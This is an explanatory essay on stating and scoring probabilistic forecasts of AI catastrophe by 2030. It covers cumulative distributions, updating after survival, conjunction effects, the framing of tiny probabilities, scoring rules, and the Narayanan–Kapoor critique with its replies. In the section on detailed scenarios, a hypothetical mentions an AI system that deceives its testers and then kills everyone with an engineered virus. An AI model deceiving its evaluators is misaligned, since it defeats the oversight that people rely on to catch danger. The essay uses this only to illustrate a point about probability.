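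Evaluating a claim about 2030 requires the forecaster's probability for that date, which a median year does not provide. A forecaster whose median year for superhuman AI is 2040 could give it a 45% probability of arriving by the end of 2030. Another who spreads all their probability evenly between 2035 and 2045 has the same median but a probability of zero by 2030.

The remedy is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Forecasters can build one by either naming the years by which the event becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely, or giving its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, used both methods and averaged the results. The two should produce the same curve, but the answers differed on every prediction question and in pilot studies. Forecasters can check their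 own answers for this mismatch. If their median year is 2029 but they put the probability by 2030 at 20%, at least one of the answers needs to change.

A recent example of the first method comes from LEAP. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Readers can see the 2030 probability directly.

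Such a list can mislead when beliefs are bimodal, though. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the usual method in forecasting tournaments, where organisers divide the range into bins and people put a probability on each. Asked for her 10%, 50% and 90% years, the forecaster above would answer 2029, 2040 and 2070, which looks like an ordinary forecast with a lot of uncertainty. With one bin per decade, she would have to put 45% on the 2020s, 15% on the 2040s, 40% on the 2070s and nothing on the others, and the gaps would be obvious.

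### Revising a forecast while nothing happens

On 1 January 2027 a forecaster says that there is a 20% chance of annihilation by the end of 2030. Two years later it has not happened, and no other news bears on the question. The probability the forecaster should give then depends on when they thought the danger would come.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If it is constant, the risk is the same in each of the four years for those who reach that year. The probability of surviving all four years is 0.8, so the probability of surviving each one is 0.8^(1/4), or about 0.946, and the yearly risk is about 5.4%. On 1 January 2029, two years remain, and the probability of surviving both is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894, so the remaining risk is about 10.6%.

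Now suppose the forecaster thinks that AI can't threaten humanity until 2030, so the whole 20% risk falls in that year. On this view, humanity was certain to survive 2027 and 2028, so the forecast should still be 20% on 1 January 2029.

Both cases follow from one formula. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability, as originally stated, that the event happens by time *t*, and let *T* be the deadline. If the event has not happened by *t*, the probability that it will still happen by the deadline is

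(*F*(*T*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

With a constant hazard, *F* grows steadily and the result shrinks. If all the risk lies in 2030, *F*(*t*) is zero until then and the result stays the same. Many people who worry about AI would choose an assumption between these two, in which the danger grows as the systems improve. The right-hand column below assumes that the hazard rate doubles each year.

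| Date, if nothing has happened | Constant hazard | All risk in 2030 | Hazard doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 January 2028 | 15.4% | 20% | 18.8% |
| 1 January 2029 | 10.6% | 20% | 16.3% |
| 1 January 2030 | 5.4% | 20% | 11.2% |
| 1 January 2031 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of annihilation by 2030 still gives 20% in January 2029. They may always have expected most of the risk to come late. They may have expected a steady risk, so that their estimate would fall as the deadline approached, and then seen something alarming that offset the fall. Or they may have kept repeating the number without thinking about it. Outsiders can't tell which unless the forecaster stated at the start how the risk was spread over time, as well as the total.

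Forecasts with rolling deadlines are harder to evaluate. If the risk were the same every year, Evan Hubinger could repeat his ">10% within the next decade" annually without contradicting himself. Each repetition would be a new forecast with a new deadline, so a reader evaluating the one from September 2026 has to hold it to its 2036 date.

A forecaster can also learn about the hazard itself from humanity's survival. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in four chance that AI is very dangerous, with an 80% risk of annihilation over the four years, and otherwise no risk. The total risk is again 20%. If AI were that dangerous, humanity would have had only a 45% chance of surviving the first two years, so surviving them lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 25% to about 13%. The remaining risk falls to about 7%, compared with 10.6% for someone who was sure of a constant hazard,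 so this forecaster should lose confidence in annihilation faster than the table suggests.

Some published forecasts include enough information to do this arithmetic. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Assuming that such an event occurs, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these gives 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though the results are approximate because they combine medians from different questions. If 2035 passes without such an event, an expert who held these views and learned nothing else should lower the 62% to about 45%.

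The XPT experts expected most of the danger after 2030. If the risk were the same every year, their median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 would imply about 0.3% by the end of 2030, about fifteen times the figure Hadshar reports for that date. If nothing happens by 2031, they will have almost no reason to change their figure for 2100.

Some of what looks like disagreement about danger may also be disagreement about timing. The institute's worried and sceptical groups also considered a set of bad outcomes that included extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a research director at the institute, reports that the worried group put the chance of such an outcome within 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Their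 estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A constant yearly risk that reached 30% over 1,000 years would reach about 2.7% by 2100, but the sceptics' estimate for an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%. The different definitions account for some of the gap, but the sceptics seem to have thought that the danger was mostly far off, so someone who asked them only about 2030 would have concluded that they saw no danger.

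### Why added detail makes a story less probable

A forecaster who explains how annihilation would happen usually sounds more credible than one who gives only a number. Each detail adds a condition, however, and the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler event it includes. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their answers averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their answers averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the suspension alone had to be at least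 as likely.

In a similar experiment, one group estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, while another estimated a 3.1% chance of a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the estimates can't both be sensible because the first description includes the Californian flood. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect, and the usual explanation is that people judge how well a story fits together and report that as a probability. An invasion, for example, gives two governments a reason to break off relations, and the break is hard to picture without one.

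The same applies to a story in which American and Chinese companies race each other, one releases a system that deceives its testers, and that system kills everyone with an engineered virus in 2030. The story can't be more probable than "AI kills everyone by the end of 2030", even if readers find it far easier to believe.

A reader who had never thought of an engineered virus has good reason to raise the probability of disaster after learning of this plausible route to it. But the reader then has to raise the probability of disaster in general by at least as much as the probability of disaster by virus. Forecasters can avoid rating the detailed story as more likely than the broad outcome by estimating the broad outcome first and then dividing that figure. Someone who puts annihilation at 10% and thinks a virus would be the means in one case out of five has a probability of 2% for the virus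 story. Adding details such as a race or a year can only lower that figure.

Sceptics sometimes misuse the same arithmetic by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to catastrophe and concluding that catastrophe is very unlikely. The product is the probability of that route only. Five mutually exclusive routes at 2% each would give a total of 10%. To use a chain of steps against a forecast of annihilation, a critic has to show that every route includes those steps. Some steps meet this test, such as somebody building an AI system capable of killing everyone.

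### Tiny probabilities and how people write them

Many of the forecasts for 2030 are far below 1%, and the way a survey collects such answers can affect them more than the respondents' beliefs do. Evidence for this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the XPT, a forecasting tournament. The institute's researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

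In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample the question in a different way. They first gave ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
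|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No respondent could hold both beliefs. Someone who sincerely answers 1 in 15 million thinks humanity is fifty times less likely to go extinct this century than they are to die by lightning.

The experiment can't establish that the percentages were inflated and the odds show what people really think, because the researchers changed both the answer format and the examples. People who answer in percentages may stay between 1 and 99 because those are the percentages they see every day, which would raise their estimates of very unlikely events. But people who have just read the odds for lightning and for a newborn becoming president may pick a number close to those, which would lower their estimates. The median answer of 1 in 15 million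 is close to the presidential example. Separating the two effects would take four groups: percentages with and without the examples, and odds with and without them.

They would also need to run the test on experts and superforecasters, because the public debate relies on their forecasts. When Bouchard raised the 750,000-fold difference in November 2025, one of the LEAP report's authors replied that the panel would include tests of framing and the institute would share more about them. It does not seem to have published a result yet. Until it does, the XPT experts' 0.02% and the superforecasters' one in a million are best read as "well below 1%". The ranking of the two groups is probably more reliable than the factor of 200 between them.

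Format also changes how readers react to a number. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", and "5 in 100" as riskier still. This may partly explain the experiment. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming and "0.1%" sounds negligible, someone who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" will need much longer odds in the "1 in X" format. For probabilities under 1%, the paper recommends using frequencies, because percentages run into decimals, and not comparing "1 in X" figures with different Xs. The XPT medians would then be 200 in a million for the experts and 1 in a million for the superforecasters, which most people can compare at a glance.

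Surveys with fixed answer boxes hide differences between small probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard, whose members chose from seven boxes. The lowest was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would tick the same box as someone who thinks it is 4%, which is 40,000 times as high. A 4% risk of extinction would justify enormous expense to reduce it. The study adapted its question from the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers could write any number.

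Even a well-designed survey has little evidence to draw on for such forecasts. Karger told 80,000 Hours that most of what is known about how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of improbable events. He said the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

### Admitting that the evidence is weak

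Two people can both say 10% but differ in how firmly they hold that estimate. One has studied the question for years and doubts that anything in the next twelve months will move her estimate by more than a point or two. The other picked 10% because it sounded about right and would switch to 2% or 40% after one good argument. To tell the public how firm their estimate is, forecasters commonly add a note to the number, give a range, or refuse to give any number.

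A forecaster might add a note to the number, such as "10%, and a year from now I expect to be at either 3% or about 30%." Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a one in four chance of moving to 31% and a three in four chance of moving to 3% average out at 10%. A forecaster who expects their probability to rise on average should raise it now.

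This approach also works for people who feel torn between two models of the world. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, depending on some fact not yet known, should say 25%. They should bet at that probability, and for a single event it gives the best expected Brier score. The forecaster then explains in the note what the 25% depends on. Without the note, readers would assume the forecaster thinks the risk is about a quarter, when they are almost certain that it is not.

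A range, such as "between 5% and 30%", seems more honest to many people than a single number, but a reader may not know whether it covers the opinions of several experts, changes in the forecaster's own estimate, or a belief that can't be narrowed further. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to score a range fairly. The obvious method, using whichever number in the range turns out best, would give a perfect score to anyone who said "0% to 100%".

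Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, explain why a better scoring formula would not solve this problem. An imprecise forecaster's belief is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 5% to 30%, so each possible report has an expected score for every probability in the set. Under the Brier score, saying 10% has a better expected score than saying 20% if the chance is really 5%, but a worse one if it is really 30%, so the forecaster can't rank the two reports.

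Earlier writers had proved between 2012 and 2015, and again in 2017, that strictly proper scoring rules for such forecasts are impossible, and Singh and colleagues recover the result in their own framework. It applies when the score depends only on the reported range and the outcome, chance plays no part in the scoring, and the forecaster has no guidance on how to weigh the probabilities in the range. A short argument shows where the contradiction arises. Ana believes the chance is exactly 10%. Ben believes only that it lies between 5% and 30%. A rule that rewards honesty has to do two things:

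- Ana must expect a better score from saying "10%" than from saying "5% to 30%".
- Ben must expect at least as good a score from saying "5% to 30%" as from saying "10%", whichever probability in his range is correct.

Ben's range includes 10%. If 10% is the correct probability, his expected scores are the same as Ana's, and the rule would have to rank "10%" both ahead of "5% to 30%" and not ahead of it, which no formula can do.

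Singh and colleagues get around the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. A minister who has to base a decision on a range might act on its average or, if she is cautious, on its worst case. If she tells the forecaster which rule she will use, he can compare his possible reports. But if she always takes the midpoint, "5% to 30%" and "10% to 25%" both become 17.5%, and he has no reason to report the one he believes. So the minister tells him only the probability that she will use each rule, and picks one at random. In a simplified version, she might score the low end of his range half the time and the high end the other half, so he does best by reporting both ends honestly. Singh and colleagues show that a randomised score of this kind is strictly proper for ranges.

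The method suits a government that commissions forecasts, because the government can announce its rules beforehand. It helps little with public claims about 2030, because Hubinger and Hinton have no single decision-maker to consult and their readers would use many different rules. A person whose belief is a range can still publish it alongside a single number, and others can score that number.

Refusing to give a number avoids false precision, and it is defensible on a question where the answer format can move the median by a factor of 750,000. Some critics go further and argue that governments should not use such numbers at all. But people who refuse usually describe the risk in words, and listeners fill in their own figures. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, wondered whether somebody who calls the risk from AI "high" means 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%, or 80%.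 Karger argues for asking for numbers because the people who debate policy already assume that the risk is above zero and large enough to matter, and seldom say what figure they start from. He also accepts that officials may be right not to "just take a number and run" without the reasoning behind it.

For a claim about 2030, a number with a note seems the best of these options. Nobody can learn anything from comparing a refusal with events, and the public can't honestly score a range on its own. A complete statement, using the four outcomes from the earlier list, might be: "I think there is a 1% chance that fewer than 5,000 people will be alive by the end of 2030, a 3% chance that some other disaster will have killed more than 10% of humanity by then, a 2% chance that the agreed measures of abundance will have been met, and a 94% chance of anything else. Three-quarters of the risk of disaster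 falls in 2029 and 2030. My evidence is thin, and within a year I could easily halve or double my estimates of these risks." If nothing has happened by 1 January 2029 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, readers can work out that the combined 4% risk of disaster should have fallen to about 3%, and ask why if the forecaster hasn't lowered it.

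## What a score can show after one outcome

If people are still alive on 1 January 2031, they can score every forecaster who published probabilities for a full list of outcomes in 2030. The score will depend on the outcome and the scoring rule, and two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Under any rule, a single outcome is weak evidence about whose probabilities were reasonable.

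### Three forecasters and an ordinary 2030

Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to five outcomes, ordered from worst to best. A expects one of the extremes, B expects something fairly ordinary, and C has no idea and gives every outcome the same probability.

| Outcome at the end of 2030 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annihilation | 30% | 1% | 20% |
| Lesser catastrophe | 5% | 9% | 20% |
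| Ordinary change | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Large gains | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| Utopia | 40% | 3% | 20% |

If ordinary change happens, each forecaster's log score depends only on the probability they gave it. B gets ln 0.7, or −0.36, and A and C both get ln 0.2, or −1.61. Many readers will find that tie odd, since A put 70% on annihilation and utopia together while C put only 40%.

A gave 2030 a 30% chance of avoiding both extremes and C gave it 60%, so C did twice as well on that question. But A put 20 of those 30 points on ordinary change, while C put only 20 of 60 there, so A did twice as well on which non-extreme outcome would happen. These advantages cancel, so A and C get the same log score. C would have beaten A if the only options had been "annihilation", "utopia" and "anything else", so the log score depends on how finely the question writer divides the outcomes.

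### When closeness should count

The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, gives credit for probability placed near the outcome. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. For each gap between neighbouring outcomes, the judge asks whether the result was "this bad or worse", works out the Brier score for that yes-or-no question, and adds up the answers. With *K* outcomes in order, let *F*ₖ be the total probability that the forecaster gave to the first *k* of them, and let *O*ₖ be 1 if the real outcome was among those *k* and 0 if it was not. Then

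Ranked probability score = (*F*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*F*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*F*ₖ₋₁ − *O*ₖ₋₁)², with the last term at *k* = *K* − 1

Lower is better. Five outcomes have four gaps, and if ordinary change happens the sums come out like this:

| Was the outcome… | Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annihilation? | No | 30% | 1% | 20% |
| a lesser catastrophe or worse? | No | 35% | 10% | 40% |
| ordinary change or worse? | Yes | 55% | 80% | 60% |
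| large gains or worse? | Yes | 60% | 97% | 80% |
| **Ranked probability score** | | **0.575** | **0.051** | **0.40** |

A's figure, for instance, is 0.30² + 0.35² + 0.45² + 0.40². Some writers divide the sum by the number of gaps, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does. Here that would make all three figures a quarter as large without changing the ranking. The score is strictly proper. With only two outcomes there is one gap, and the score equals the Brier score.

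C now clearly beats A, because most of A's probability lay at the two ends, far from what happened. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) isolates this effect in an example with five bands of wind farm output. Two forecasters both gave 60% to the band that occurred. The first put the other 40% on the neighbouring bands, and the second put it on the most distant ones. Both scored 0.76 under a quadratic score, the same kind of rule as Brier's, but the first did better under the ranked probability score.

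People who forecast football have argued over whether near misses deserve credit. Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that a good scoring rule should account for a draw being closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disagrees, and one of Constantinou and Fenton's own examples supports him. In that example, the home team wins. One forecast had given 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other had given 60%, 20% and 20%. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, favours the first forecast by 0.195 to 0.200, although it gave the home win less probability. Wheatcroft also built pairs of forecasters from the betting odds on 39,343 matches, with one of each pair always knowing the true probabilities. The log score usually identified the forecaster who knew them more reliably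 than the Brier score or the ranked probability score did. His test is less informative about pairs in which both forecasters are wrong, which is the normal case, and he leaves that for later work.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes an objection that applies directly to A. He shows that the continuous version of the ranked probability score is at its best when the outcome falls on the forecast's median, however little probability the forecaster put there. A's median is ordinary change. Here are the ranked probability scores for every possible outcome:

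| If this happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annihilation | 1.275 | 1.831 | 1.20 |
| Lesser catastrophe | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary change | 0.575 | 0.051 | 0.40 |
| Large gains | 0.675 | 0.651 | 0.60 |
| Utopia | 0.875 | 1.591 | 1.20 |

A gets her best score if ordinary change happens, even though she thought it half as likely as utopia. If annihilation happens, C scores better than A, even though A gave it 30% and C gave it 20%, because the 40% that A put on utopia counts heavily against her. A forecaster who considers the two extremes more likely than the middle has some reason to object to these results.

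A score should count closeness when forecasters agree on the order of the outcomes, the steps between them are similar in size and the boundaries are arbitrary. Bands of economic growth are a good example, since a forecaster who put 80% on growth of 3% to 4% has not failed badly if growth is 4.1%. The score suits the five outcomes above poorly because it treats the step from a lesser catastrophe to annihilation as equal to the step from ordinary change to large gains, which almost nobody believes. Some futures, such as very fast growth alongside AI systems that nobody controls, can't be placed on a single scale. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs proper scores for categories related in any pattern, but someone still has to choose the pattern, and forecasters who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

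The log score is better for showing whose beliefs the outcome supports. Judges can also report the ranked probability score, as long as they say so before the date.

### How little survival proves

Du's other reason for using the log score is that the gap between two forecasters' scores has a plain meaning. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable one forecaster made the observed outcome than the other did. B gave ordinary change 70% and A gave it 20%, so the outcome favours B by 3.5 to 1. A reader who had thought A and B equally likely to have the right picture of the world should now put B at 78% and A at 22%.

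For a forecast of annihilation the calculation is short. Someone who put it at probability *p* gave survival 1 − *p*, so survival favours a forecaster at *p* over one at *q* by

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

| Rival forecast of annihilation | How strongly survival favours a 1% forecaster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.9 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 |

Marcus Williams gave a 70% chance that humanity would not survive three years without regulation or a joint slowdown. If those conditions hold and humanity survives, that will be modest evidence against his forecast, because survival is 3.3 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under his. Survival would be very weak evidence against a 10% forecast. A reader who started out giving equal weight to forecasts of 1% and 10% would then give them 52% and 48%. The odds between the XPT superforecasters' forecast of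 one in a million and the AI experts' 0.02% would shift by a factor of only 1.0002, so survival alone would leave their dispute almost unchanged from 2022 to 2031.

The ratio between 1% and 10% is so small because both forecasters expected to survive, one with 99% confidence and the other with 90%.

More questions would help, because the log scores of independent questions add up, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, so the likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a series of unlikely disasters and a rival gives practically 0%. Each time a disaster doesn't happen, the ratio in the rival's favor is multiplied by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes 29 questions without a disaster, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If the rival says 1%, the ratio is multiplied by only 1.1 each time, and it takes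 32.

All 32 questions must come out "no", because a single disaster would cut the odds from 21 to 1 down to about 1.9 to 1. The questions must also be independent. Repeating the same AI forecast for 29 years doesn't meet that condition, because one mistaken idea about AI would affect every answer.

The worse forecaster can also get the better score, as Wheatcroft shows with a football match. One forecast gives a home win a 100% chance. Another gives it 90% and a draw 10%, which are the true chances. The home team wins nine times out of ten, and the overconfident forecast then scores better. Similarly, if humanity survived, whoever gave annihilation the lowest probability would score best, even if that probability was too low.

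### The case that these numbers should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate these probabilities or to find out who is good at estimating them.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state must be able to explain to its citizens why it is restricting their freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence and give the number alone no weight. So a forecaster needs a justification that a sceptic could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor think this justification can come only from past cases, theory or the forecaster's own judgement.

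Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the answer might shift by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. Choosing similar cases is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

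A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have counted thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate the energy that would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far shakier than the ones used for asteroids. The assumptions also don't cover loss of control.

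That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main example is the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons were speculation that anybody might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

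Narayanan and Kapoor see several obstacles to trusting a forecaster on the basis of a good record. Forecasting elections well is not evidence of skill on questions about aliens, and AI extinction is about as far from the events on anyone's record. Long-range forecasts take too long to settle, though Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring might avoid the wait. A record made up mostly of everyday questions also hides mistakes about rare events. If forecaster A gives rare dangers a 1% chance and forecaster B gives them one in a million, A may have the better overall score while exaggerating every rare danger by a factor of thousands.

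They suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high P(doom) signals commitment. They also argue that the log score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens can never recover, so a person with a wide range of estimates does best to pick from its upper end.

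That last argument is the weakest. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates, like the one torn between 1% and 49%, does best under a proper rule by reporting her average, which can be far above her median. Narayanan and Kapoor note this in a footnote and suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But the average is also the probability at which she should bet, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. If she exaggerated by reporting a higher number, her expected log score would be worse.

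They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they have no objection to forecasting AI milestones, where records can build up. They advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

To support their point about rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, but G never goes below 1%, so she says 1% when the truth is 0.2%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that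 a habit of overestimating rare risks can't be detected.

The result depends on F and G answering different questions, and working through the log score shows why.

Call G's floor *ε*, here 0.01. The two forecasts differ only when the true probability *p* is below *ε*. On such a question F's expected advantage is

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)) ≈ *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*

Averaging over all questions means integrating this from 0 to *ε*. The first term gives −*ε*²/4 and the rest gives *ε*²/2, so F's advantage per question is *ε*²/4, or 0.000025.

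Luck is much larger. On a random question F's log score averages −1/2, and the average of its square is 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. G's is almost identical. If each answers *N* questions of their own, the gap between their averages has a variance of 1/(2*N*). For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F's advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations:

*ε*²/4 = 1.645 / √(2*N*), so *N* ≈ 21.6/*ε*⁴ ≈ 2.2 billion

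Narayanan and Kapoor use the same *ε*⁴ in their footnote but leave out the constants, so their figure is about twenty times too low. For the Brier score, the advantage is *ε*³/3 and the variance of one score is 7/180. This gives 1.9/*ε*⁶, or about 1.9 trillion, which is close to their Brier figure.

Now let F and G answer the same questions. When an event with a 60% chance fails to happen, both lose the same amount, and the luck cancels. Only the questions below the floor can separate them. There, nearly all of the variation comes from the rare occasions when the event happens and F does worse than G by ln(*ε*/*p*). Integrating *p* ln²(*p*/*ε*) from 0 to *ε* gives a variance of *ε*²/4 per question, and so

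*N* ≈ 1.645² × (*ε*²/4) / (*ε*²/4)² = 10.8/*ε*² ≈ 108,000

Under the Brier score, F loses about 2(*ε* − *p*) more than G when the event happens. The variance is *ε*⁴/3. *N* is 8.1/*ε*², or about 81,000 when *ε* is 0.01.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, different questions | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
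| Recalculated, different questions | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Recalculated, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The bottom row is rough because it relies on a bell curve, and only about five of the events below the floor would happen among the 108,000 questions. Allowing for that raises the log figure to around 140,000, which is still thousands of times smaller than the figure for forecasters who answer different questions. Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions.

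Most of those questions also don't help distinguish F from G, because the two agree on 99% of them. A judge who used only questions to which F gave a probability below 1% would therefore need between 1,000 and 2,000.

The thought experiment also has little to do with the exaggeration the paper criticises, which is saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. With true probabilities spread evenly, half of the questions below the floor have a true chance above 0.5%, and G overstates those by less than a factor of two. If a forecaster said 1% on a series of one-in-a-million questions and a rival gave the right number, each "no" would favour the rival by 1.01 to 1, and about 300 of them would together favour the rival by 20 to 1. A single "yes" would favour the first forecaster by 10,000 to 1.

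So a test designed for the purpose can detect a habit of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary record, full of elections and economic figures, would not reveal it, and that nobody can collect 300 independent questions about extinction. The test would have to use questions about other rare events, and skill at those, or at short-range questions generally, may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore rests mainly on the lack of comparable events, and their statistical argument adds less than it seems to.

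### The replies

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in August 2024 with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman (2024) does not dispute the calculation but defends the use of numerical forecasts. Like Karger, she prefers them to vague words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves. Governments have to plan for many risks that have few comparable events. She cites James Acton, who wrote that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons is about as hard as predicting a present-day American election from the results up to 1804, but who thinks it is worth trying anyway.

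Her best evidence is a Metaculus question, opened on 11 December 2021, about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community forecast was 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers published confident headlines to the contrary. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a fair case for using forecasting crowds on a unique event, but a weaker one for using them on extinction, because troops were visibly gathering at the border and the answer came within three months.

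Hickman also says that forecasters should state in advance what would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance, and the worrier 80%, to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. When the attack happens, she has the sceptic move to one in a thousand and the worrier to 10.2%. The worrier's numbers are consistent, but the sceptic's aren't. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's original figure for extinction by any route. The sceptic could consistently move to one in 10,000 at most. This looks like a slip, since Hickman calls the change tenfold when it is a thousandfold, and her idea still holds with the figure corrected. Nobody could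 have found the mistake if the forecasts had been worded as "unlikely" and "rather more worrying".

Hickman agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more than the tone of either piece suggests. Both want track records on nearer-term AI questions, and Hickman says that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust. She also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast when they say that restricting AI would probably raise the risk, and she asks by how much. A commenter on their essay similarly argued that if the estimates are unreliable, the uncertainty should apply in both directions.

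Cosmos Institute's later essay *Not Even Wrong* takes the criticism further, arguing that a P(doom) describes the speaker's state of mind and that the world can't correct it. If someone says 30%, neither survival nor catastrophe would show that they were wrong, because the forecast allows for both. According to the essay, two people at 95% and 50% are both consistent, and no observation could settle which of them is right. It contrasts them with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out in 1662 that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six, a figure anyone could check against the parish records.

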